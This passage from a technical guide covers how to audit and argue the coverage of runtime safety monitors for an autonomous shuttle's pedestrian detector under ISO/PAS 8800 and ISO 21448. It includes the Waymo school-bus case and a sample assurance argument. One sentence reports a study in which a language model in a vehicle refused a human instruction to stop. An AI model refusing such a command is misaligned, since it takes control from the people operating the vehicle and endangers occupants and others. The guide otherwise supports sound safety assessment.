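| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. Scaling up both groups to account for patients without a biopsy gives 67 detected cancers out of 117, or 57%.

Reviewing more alarms cannot make up for leaving out the encounters that raised no alarm. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for filters that select documents for review, and the argument carries over to monitors. Two fleets could have identical alarms and identical review results even if one had no failures in its unalarmed encounters and the other had a failure in every one. A reviewer who looks only at alarms would see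 the same evidence in both cases.

### Auditing encounters without an alarm

The remedy is to review a random sample of the encounters in which nothing seemed to happen. The developers draw 1,000 of the 99,800 unalarmed encounters, and reviewers find hazardous failures in two of them:

missed failures ≈ 99,800 × 2 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 200

coverage ≈ 90 ÷ (90 + 200) = 31%

The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in unalarmed encounters is 0.024% to 0.72%. This corresponds to 24 to 719 missed failures, and to coverage of 79% to 11%. The interval applies only to this period of service because it treats the count of 90 confirmed failures as exact.

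The interval is wide because each miss in the sample represents about 100 failures. If the reviewers had found one miss, the estimate would have been 47%, and if they had found three, 23%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because its sample contained no missed cases, but a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

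An audit that finds no failures therefore does not prove complete coverage. If an audit of 1,000 unalarmed encounters finds no failures, the whole pool could still contain about 300 at 95% confidence, so the developers could claim only 23% coverage. To claim 90%, they would have to show that the monitor missed no more than ten failures, which would take about 24,000 audited encounters with no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that even an audit that adapts as it goes cannot improve much on random sampling here. The number of reviews must grow in proportion to the pool's size divided by the number of misses to be ruled out.

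The sample also has to be random. If the shuttle keeps only the footage around alarms and hard braking, most encounters that triggered neither are lost before sampling. If the list of encounters comes from the network and monitor, it may omit a person whom both missed. The developers should therefore choose random stretches of driving in advance, save all the sensor data from them and count the encounters afterwards.

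Reviewers make mistakes as well. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues allowed for this when they planned a review of AI agent logs in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). About 60 clean logs would be enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% if reviewers noticed every flaw, but the team assumed that people notice 80% of flaws and raised the number to 75. If the shuttle's reviewers noticed only 80% of the misses in the audit, the coverage estimate would fall by nearly five percentage points.

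Reviewers should not know which encounters triggered an alarm, because knowing may influence their judgement. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) took a similar precaution when it audited face-recognition data for people who appear in both training and test sets. Its reviewers saw the images in random order, without the score that had led the software to flag them.

### Narrowing the interval with a stratified audit

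A stratified audit divides the unalarmed encounters into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size:

missed failures ≈ sum over groups of (encounters in the group × share of audited encounters with a hazardous failure)

The first step is to remove encounters in which a hazardous failure was impossible. Suppose wheel-speed records show that the shuttle was standing at a stop in 80,000 of the 99,800 encounters. The developers can then use all 1,000 reviews on the other 19,800.

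The second step is to review the most suspicious encounters in full. Suppose an offline model finds a person whom the network missed in 400 of the 19,800 encounters. Reviewers check all 400, then use the remaining 600 reviews on a random sample of the other 19,400. With invented but consistent results:

| How the developers use 1,000 reviews | Failures found | Estimated missed failures | Coverage | 95% interval |
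|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all 99,800 | 2 | 200 | 31% | 11% to 79% |
| Random sample of the 19,800 with the shuttle moving | 10 | 198 | 31% | 20% to 49% |
| All 400 suspicious encounters, and 600 of the other 19,400 | 180 and 1 | 212 | 30% | 20% to 33% |

The count of 180 failures in the suspicious group has no sampling error, so the monitor must have missed at least that many. This lowers the upper end of the interval from 49% to 33%. The lower end stays at 20% because it depends on the quiet group, where the single failure found could represent as many as 180. Only reviewing more quiet encounters can raise it. These reviews rarely find failures, but without them the estimate includes only the failures that the offline model can recognise.

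Evaluators can also divide the encounters by the monitor's score, since encounters that score just below the alarm threshold are more likely to contain failures. To check whether flags were correct, *Contamination at the Operating Point* sampled ten people from each of six bands of its score, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the threshold.

Rare groups need separate samples. If 2% of encounters involve wheelchair users, a random audit of 1,000 encounters will include only about 20 of these. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which studies audits of data releases, calculates that collecting 500 records from a group this rare may require screening roughly 25,000. A stratified audit saves reviewers' time, but someone still has to screen records to find the cases.

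### Driverless taxis and school buses

No company or regulator appears to have published a runtime monitor's coverage calculated from operating records and an audit of cases where the monitor raised no alarm. The closest public example with numbers involves Waymo's driverless taxis, which illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children.

According to Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the company's cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as being in its way and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo found the first known event, on 22 September, by reviewing fleet data. That event had not led to a police citation. Waymo later linked 12 citations to the same behaviour and updated all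 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It reported no collisions.

Dangerous behaviour that harms nobody usually leaves no record, but the school district in Austin, Texas, had an independent record from cameras on its buses. It had fitted them to all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. The publication's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by the middle of January 2026, some of them after the software update.

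In one of the later violations, on 12 January, a car stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators. Without the video, the encounter might have looked like a routine question and answer.

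These counts are not enough to calculate coverage. The public accounts do not include how many of the violations Waymo found before the district reported them, or how many happened near buses without cameras. The 12 citations and the 24 violations also cover different periods and causes. A review of fleet data after the event is not a monitor in the sense used here, because it cannot stop the car. Even so, the case shows how much an independent sensor can add. If Waymo matched its own list of events against the district's, it could estimate how many both had missed, subject to the usual limitations of capture-recapture estimates.

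### Drift and when to estimate again

A coverage estimate from the summer may not hold in the winter. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, distinguish three kinds of drift:

- Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as the arrival of snow.
- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers. For the shuttle, this could happen if the town removed the kerbs from a street, so that a person standing in a familiar spot was now in the shuttle's path.
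- Label drift is a change in the mix of the model's predictions, such as more marked people on market days.

Correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so developers commonly track data drift and label drift instead of measuring performance. Both are poor substitutes for measuring coverage. Winter coats may change the images a great deal without affecting the monitor. A new care home on the route may add many failures that the monitor misses, even if the images hardly change.

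The number of alarms is no more reliable. If the network's hazardous failures doubled from 290 to 580 and the monitor still detected only 90, coverage would halve to 16%, but the developers would count the same 200 alarms.

Repeating the audit tests coverage directly, but a small audit is slow to detect changes. Suppose the developers review 1,000 random unalarmed encounters every month, normally find about two failures, and investigate if they find six or more. This rule would give a false warning about once every 60 months. If the number of missed failures doubled, the rule would give a warning in only about one month in five. Reviewing every suspicious encounter would reveal the change much sooner, as long as the offline model could recognise the new failures.

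Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that best practices and validated methods for tracking AI after release were still at an early stage. Their report for the US standards institute NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and lists drift detection among the open challenges.

The developers should therefore decide in advance what would make them estimate coverage again. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework that has not been tested in practice, attaches an expiry date and a list of invalidating conditions to each conclusion about a system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats breaches of measurable safety limits as a sign that the safety argument may need updating. For the shuttle, reasonable triggers would be:

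- a change to the network, the monitor, its threshold or a sensor;
- a new route, or a season that the audited recordings do not include;
- more failures in an audit than the limit set beforehand;
- a hazardous failure without an alarm that comes to light outside the audit;
- the expiry date, even if nothing else has happened.

### Field data under ISO/PAS 8800

Developers who claim conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 have duties of this kind under clause 14, "Measures during operation". Subclause 14.4 covers planning for operation, 14.5 covers periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and 14.6 covers technical safety measures and guidance on safe use. Subclause 14.7 covers field data collection, and 14.8 covers evaluating risk in the field, countermeasures, and retraining and re-approval. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises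 the main obligations as continuous monitoring, a defined way to respond to unacceptable risks, and re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to service.

Industry practice is at an early stage. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed industry professionals and researchers for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. They found that some knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it.

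An audit of unalarmed encounters can be part of field data collection, but the developers have to plan it before service begins because the shuttle must be able to save the recordings. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for this during development. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists a requirement to identify AI safety requirements that support the safety measures used in operation. Its worked example, a stop-sign detector, ends before the operating stage. For the shuttle, one such requirement could be to save all sensor data from a random 1% of driving time, whether or not anything seemed to go wrong.

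## Presenting evidence of monitor effectiveness under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448

Saved recordings, staged tests and injected faults each give the shuttle's developers a different number. An assessor must judge whether those numbers justify letting the shuttle carry passengers. The developers present the numbers under ISO/PAS 8800, which requires an argument that safety measures such as the monitor are effective, and ISO 21448, which requires a criterion for acceptable risk and evidence that the vehicle meets it.

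### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800 has no table of coverage values like the one for sensors in ISO 26262-5. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptable. The document instead sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines such an argument as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim with systematic arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions.

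ISO/PAS 8800 treats malfunctions and functional insufficiencies differently. As Hawkins restates the requirements, developers must fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults pose no unreasonable risk. For functional insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 extends the concepts of ISO 21448 and adds a causal model of how they arise. The shuttle's safety file therefore needs one coverage figure for injected hardware faults and another for the network's own mistakes.

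The most important requirement for a monitor comes from the design stage. Developers must define sufficient architectural measures, such as a monitor, or development measures, such as retraining the network on better data, to reduce the risk from AI errors. They must also argue that the chosen combination is effective. Because the requirement applies to the combination, the coverage the monitor needs depends on how reliable the network is.

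Three other requirements in Hawkins's list also affect the evidence for a monitor:

- Each test case for an AI component must have pass and fail criteria, so the developers should fix the minimum coverage before they run the test.
- Developers must evaluate the differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle. A monitor that responds in 20 milliseconds on a workstation might take 200 in the shuttle, which would use up much of the half second available.
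- Developers must tell the vehicle-level team if the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space. If coverage collapses in low sun, that team can keep the shuttle off the road at those times.

Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, with subclauses on categories of evidence (8.5.2), the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments (8.6), and evaluation of the argument (8.7). For the shuttle, 85% coverage could be a quantitative target. A qualitative argument could explain why dirt on the camera would not also blind the laser scanner. The developers need both, because a test can measure coverage only in the conditions it includes.

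Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800 describes possible measures, which in the August 2024 draft included architectural redundancy, detection of unfamiliar inputs and data shifts, uncertainty estimates and monitoring of the environment. The annex is informative, so developers can choose measures from it, but they cannot claim that a monitor is effective just because the annex lists its type.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies when machine learning is itself the safety mechanism. If the shuttle's monitor were a second neural network, it would need its own safety requirements, data and verification. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes a division in which ISO 26262 covers non-AI elements and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models. The laser comparison is conventional code, so it would fall under ISO 26262.

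That paper's case study pairs a learned battery-charge estimator with a simple monitor. It uses the sensor table in ISO 26262-5 as a checklist of failure modes and test methods, and assigns the failure modes to either the monitor or the estimator. According to the paper, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every one of that component's failure modes. For example, if the laser comparison cannot detect people hidden behind a low wall, the person detector has to meet a requirement for those people on its own.

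Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 normative requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 and note that no law requires companies to comply with it. ISO already lists the 2024 edition as due for revision, so a safety file should name the edition it follows.

### Work products in the BSI use case

Hawkins's use case for BSI applies the document to a component that finds stop signs. At each stage, the developers produce work products (documents and test results) and add a fragment to the assurance argument. The right-hand column below adapts this to the shuttle's monitor.

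| Stage | Work products in the use case | Equivalent for the shuttle's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Input space definition, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies | Route and conditions, minimum coverage, maximum false stops per hour, conditions in which the monitor does badly |
| Design | Architecture, development process, implemented component | The monitor's data sources, the method for setting its threshold, the released version |
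| Data | Dataset requirements, safety analysis, evidence from each phase of the data lifecycle | Numbers of real and staged failures needed in each scenario class, analysis of missing kinds |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated system, validation report | Coverage on failures the designers have not seen, then coverage with the monitor installed |

Two of Hawkins's practices are worth copying. People who did not develop the model create the verification data, and they include difficult combinations of conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team also checks that its data suit the target vehicle. Its photographs came from Germany but the car was for British roads, so the team removed signs that do not exist in Britain.

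The numerical requirements need more care. One requires the component to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which a sign on the vehicle's planned path is within 80 metres. A component could meet this requirement and still completely miss one sign in 20. Hawkins explains that the system architect should specify how many detections the vehicle needs for each sign. A monitor's requirement should likewise be set per encounter.

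Another requirement allows false detections in up to about 1% of frames without a sign, which at ten frames per second would be up to about 360 an hour. The use case combines missed signs, false signs and position errors into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Hawkins cautions that developers need to understand how the separate measures combine in such a score. The shuttle's safety file should report coverage and false stops separately.

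The use case assumes that another part of the project handles random hardware failures and faults in the computer that runs the model, so it gives no example of how to present fault-injection results. It does include a preprocessing step that resembles an input monitor and may reject dark or noisy images and trigger a safe state. But none of the use case's numerical requirements specifies what share of the detector's dangerous errors this step should prevent, which is the figure the shuttle's developers need.

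### Acceptance criteria and validation targets in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 defines an acceptance criterion as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk" and a validation target as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". For example, the criterion might be a maximum number of injuries per million hours, and the target a number of test hours without a dangerous event.

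Developers can base the criterion on several principles, including that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces and that it should prevent more harm than it causes. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake must not brake without need more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains the calculation, which divides the total distance vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions.

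Most dangerous vehicle behaviour does not end in injury, so Annex C of the standard converts a limit on harm into a limit on behaviour:

accepted rate of behaviour = accepted rate of harm ÷ (*E* × *C* × *S*)

*E* is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could cause harm. *C* is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and *S* is the probability that the result is severe enough to count.

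Suppose the shuttle's acceptance criterion is three severe injuries per million hours from failing to brake for a person. The developers count only failures that put somebody in danger, so *E* is 1. If half of the people endangered cannot get out of the way and 40% of those hit suffer a severe injury, the accepted rate is 3 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.4), or 15 failures to brake per million hours.

The developers would need to drive the shuttle for 200,000 hours without a failure to brake to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. Testing the injury limit directly would take a million hours without a severe injury, so the conversion reduces the driving by four fifths if the probabilities are right.

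*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low. Recommended methods for the unknown scenarios include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term tests with a fleet. The shuttle's developers can therefore use coverage measured in low sun as evidence for that known scenario, but only failures from ordinary, randomly sampled operation can provide evidence about scenarios they have not listed.

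### Where the monitor enters the calculation

ISO 21448 defines hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. If the network misses a person but the monitor stops the shuttle in time, the network's failure does not lead to hazardous behaviour. The rate at which the shuttle fails to brake is therefore the network's hazardous failure rate multiplied by (1 − coverage).

If the network fails hazardously 100 times per million hours, the limit of 15 requires coverage of at least 85%. With a network that fails 30 times, 50% would be enough.

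The developers must not count the monitor again in the controllability factor. ISO 26262 defines controllability by how the people involved react, but Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that an automated system should count as a contributor too. An analyst can count the monitor in either the failure rate or the controllability factor, but counting it in both would give 100 × 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 failures per million hours instead of 15.

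Annex C also allows developers to set separate, easier targets for redundant channels if one working channel is enough for safety. The network and monitor seem to fit this description, but the channels must not share failure modes. Suppose the network fails 100 times per million hours, and the monitor misses 2% of all people but 15% of the people the network misses. Multiplying the network's failure rate by 2% gives two undetected failures per million hours, when the correct number is 15. Coverage measured only on the network's failures avoids this error for the conditions tested, because it already includes the cases where both fail.

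Developers who bound the failure rate and the coverage separately also need more confidence in each bound than in the combined result. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard's method adds the two chances of error. For 95% confidence in the limit of 15, the developers could show with 97.5% confidence that the network fails no more than 100 times per million hours, and with 97.5% confidence that coverage is at least 85%. Two 95% bounds would guarantee only 90% confidence in the result.

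Adding a monitor is a functional modification under ISO 21448, so the developers have to update the design and repeat the hazard analysis. The new analysis will include unnecessary stops, which need their own acceptance criterion. Suppose the developers accept two passenger injuries per million hours from unnecessary stops, and one such stop in 100,000 injures a passenger. They can then allow one unnecessary stop every five hours.

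This limit is much quicker to test. If false stops occur independently, a 100-hour trial with no more than 12 of them shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. It is harder to support the assumption that only one stop in 100,000 injures someone. Developers who have already driven for hundreds of thousands of hours to measure coverage should also report the false alarm rate.

### Criticism of the two documents

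Putze and colleagues object that ISO 21448 never requires developers to quantify risk, although its examples of acceptance criteria are mostly quantitative. They describe its mandatory statements as sparse and abstract. They also point out that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", even though ISO 21448 uses the term to define several of its central concepts. They propose defining it as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard.

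These gaps matter in practice because regulators rely on the standard. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues add that, under German rules, complying with ISO 21448 is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. A developer could therefore comply without calculating the monitor's coverage.

Putze and colleagues also criticise the formula in Annex C because it covers only one hazardous behaviour leading to one kind of harm. The shuttle could injure a pedestrian either by failing to brake or by steering the wrong way. If each behaviour were allowed to occur the full 15 times per million hours and had the same consequences, injuries could reach twice the accepted rate. They propose adding up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event.

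They also object to the assumption that *E*, *C* and *S* are known from field data and do not depend on the system. A car that usually takes motorways meets more trucks, for example, and a faster shuttle gives pedestrians less time to get out of the way. The developers should therefore remeasure these probabilities after a change in speed or route, just as they remeasure coverage after retraining.

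The most serious objection to ISO/PAS 8800 comes from Werling and colleagues, who argue that it assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's risk limit into performance requirements for the AI component. They say ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 provide no method for doing this for cars that drive without supervision. A team could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and prove that its monitor meets an 85% requirement without any evidence that 85% is enough.

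ISO/PAS 8800 supports the factual part of this objection, because it places hazard and risk analysis outside its scope and leaves it to vehicle-level standards. This division is reasonable only if those standards cover what ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. Werling and colleagues' own reply is the BMW method, which provides the missing link but depends on assumptions about shared causes of failure.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* offers another partial answer. Its example is a perception module that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may take both hands off the wheel. The paper derives nine requirements for the module from one vehicle-level requirement. One of the nine requires a safe-state request within 100 milliseconds if the module's confidence falls below 0.80. The developers then estimate the remaining risk in tests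 and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they raise the confidence threshold, for instance to 0.85, and test again.

This procedure can correct a poor requirement, but it doesn't justify 0.80 as a starting value. Raising the threshold would also cause more unnecessary requests for a safe state, so the procedure needs a limit on those too. For the shuttle, working backwards from the acceptance criterion to 85% is easier to check, provided the developers justify the probabilities.

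*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviewed ten approaches, including redundancy, simulation and scenario-based testing. It found that several were promising but none could fully replace road testing. For the shuttle, staged failures can therefore provide most of the coverage evidence, but the file must still include results from ordinary operation.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) also criticise ISO/PAS 8800 in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, which considers vehicles that pass spoken commands to a large language model. They find that the document has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means keeping a system's behaviour in line with human values and intent. In their tests, one model refused an instruction to stop. They mark several branches of their safety argument as incomplete. One of these concerns a safety monitor,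 and is incomplete because it was unclear how such a monitor would operate. The shuttle's developers should be equally open about gaps in their own argument.

### A sample argument for the person detector's monitor

Engineers often draw an assurance argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of diagram symbols. A goal is a claim that needs support, a strategy explains how smaller claims support the goal, a solution is evidence, and an assumption is a condition that the argument takes as true. A short argument can also be written in plain text, as in this example, where all the numbers are invented.

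**Claim.** With 97.5% confidence, the monitor detects at least 85% of the network's hazardous failures, counted per encounter with a person, early enough to prevent harm.

**Purpose.** If the network has no more than 100 hazardous failures per million hours, this coverage keeps failures to brake within the limit of 15 per million hours.

**Conditions.** The claim holds for:

- version 7 of the network and version 3 of the monitor, with the threshold fixed before the test;
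- the town-centre route at up to 4 metres per second, from March to November;
- no more than one false stop every five hours, measured at the same threshold;
- one year, or until the network, a sensor or the route changes.

**Evidence.** Each estimation method has a different role:

| Evidence | Result | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Staged encounters on a closed track, weighted by scenario frequencies and failure rates on the route | 184 of 200 hazardous failures detected in time; 91% after weighting, with a lower bound of 85% | Supports the claimed figure |
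| Real misses in labelled recordings, most of them harmless | 222 of 250 detected (89%) | Tests whether staged failures are easier to detect |
| Images with added fog, darkness or blur | 1,900 of 2,000 hazardous failures detected (95%) | Looks for blind spots |
| Injected hardware faults | 380 of 400 hazardous corruptions detected (95%) | Gives a separate figure for the ISO 26262 part of the file |
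| Random audit of encounters without an alarm during silent trial running | No undetected hazardous failures in 3,000 encounters | Looks for large errors in the other estimates |

The developers should not average these percentages. The 2,000 altered images would dominate the result simply because they are cheap to make.

ISO's August 2024 draft offers a useful way to organise doubts: developers attach an "assurance claim point" to an assumption, a reasoning step or an item of evidence, then justify that part separately. The sample argument needs at least four such justifications.

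The staged failures may be easier to detect than real ones. The monitor detected 92% of the staged failures before weighting and 89% of the real misses, but the margin of error on this difference is about five points, so the true gap could be five points or somewhat more. If coverage on real failures were five points lower, the lower bound on coverage would fall to about 80%, which would allow 20 failures to brake per million hours instead of 15. The developers therefore end service in low sun, which lowers the upper bound on the network's failure rate from 100 to 75 per million hours. They then reweight the coverage for the remaining hours and claim only 80%. This allows 75 × 0.20 = 15 failures to brake per million hours, which still meets the limit.

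**Are the scenario weights right?** The coverage estimate assumes they are. The developers took the weights from a year of recordings on the route, then recalculated coverage with twice as many wheelchair users. If the lower bound fell from 80% to 77%, they would add a condition to re-estimate coverage if the share of wheelchair users rises by half, and would monitor that share using recordings from service.

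The staged tests count only encounters in which the network failed, so their results account for any cause present on the track that could defeat both the network and the monitor. The tests did not include road salt on the laser's window, so the developers exclude winter from the claim. The shuttle does not run in winter until they have tested it with a dirty window.

The audit can reveal a serious mistake in the track tests, but it cannot confirm the 80% figure. With no failures in 3,000 encounters, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000. If the shuttle meets ten people an hour, that rate would allow 10,000 undetected failures per million hours, far above the limit of 15.

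One branch remains unfinished because none of this evidence gives a firm figure for kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. The developers should mark it as incomplete and state who will review the field data that clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers and what finding would stop the service.

### What an assessor should challenge

An assessor can start by tracing the coverage percentage back to a count of failures. In the sample argument, the original 85% comes from 184 detections in 200 staged failures, and the assessor can ask to see the 16 that the monitor missed. A percentage taken from a table in ISO 26262-5 applies to broken sensors, and one taken from a research paper applies to another network with a different threshold. In either case, the claim has no support until the developers test the monitor on their own network's failures.

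The assessor should next compare version numbers to confirm that the network, monitor and threshold in the test report match those in the vehicle. Software fingerprints are better evidence than names because teams sometimes retrain a network without renaming it. If only the network has changed, they should ask which hazardous failures are new and whether the monitor detected them.

If all the failures in the report are artificial, the assessor should ask for the detection rate on real misses, even if there are only 50. A developer with no real misses can still present the result as a search for blind spots, but should not call it the monitor's coverage in service. The assessor should also ask who selected the failures and whether the monitor's designers had seen them.

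If the file gives no false alarm rate, the assessor should ask for false stops per hour of ordinary driving, at the settings the developers used to measure coverage. Testing coverage at a sensitive setting and false stops at a tolerant one would not show that the monitor can achieve both results at the same setting.

Some problems appear only when the assessor compares parts of the file. The hazard analysis might list injuries per hour while the test report gives coverage per image, or the developers might have counted the monitor's effect in both the failure rate and controllability. The assessor should also look for failures that the monitor cannot detect and check that a requirement on the network or a restriction on service addresses each one.

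Finally, the assessor should ask what result would have made the developers withdraw the claim. A team that set its pass criterion in advance can answer with a dated document that states the limit, such as no more than 17 undetected failures in 200. If the team chose 85% only after seeing the results, the assessor should ask for a new test on failures that nobody has used before.
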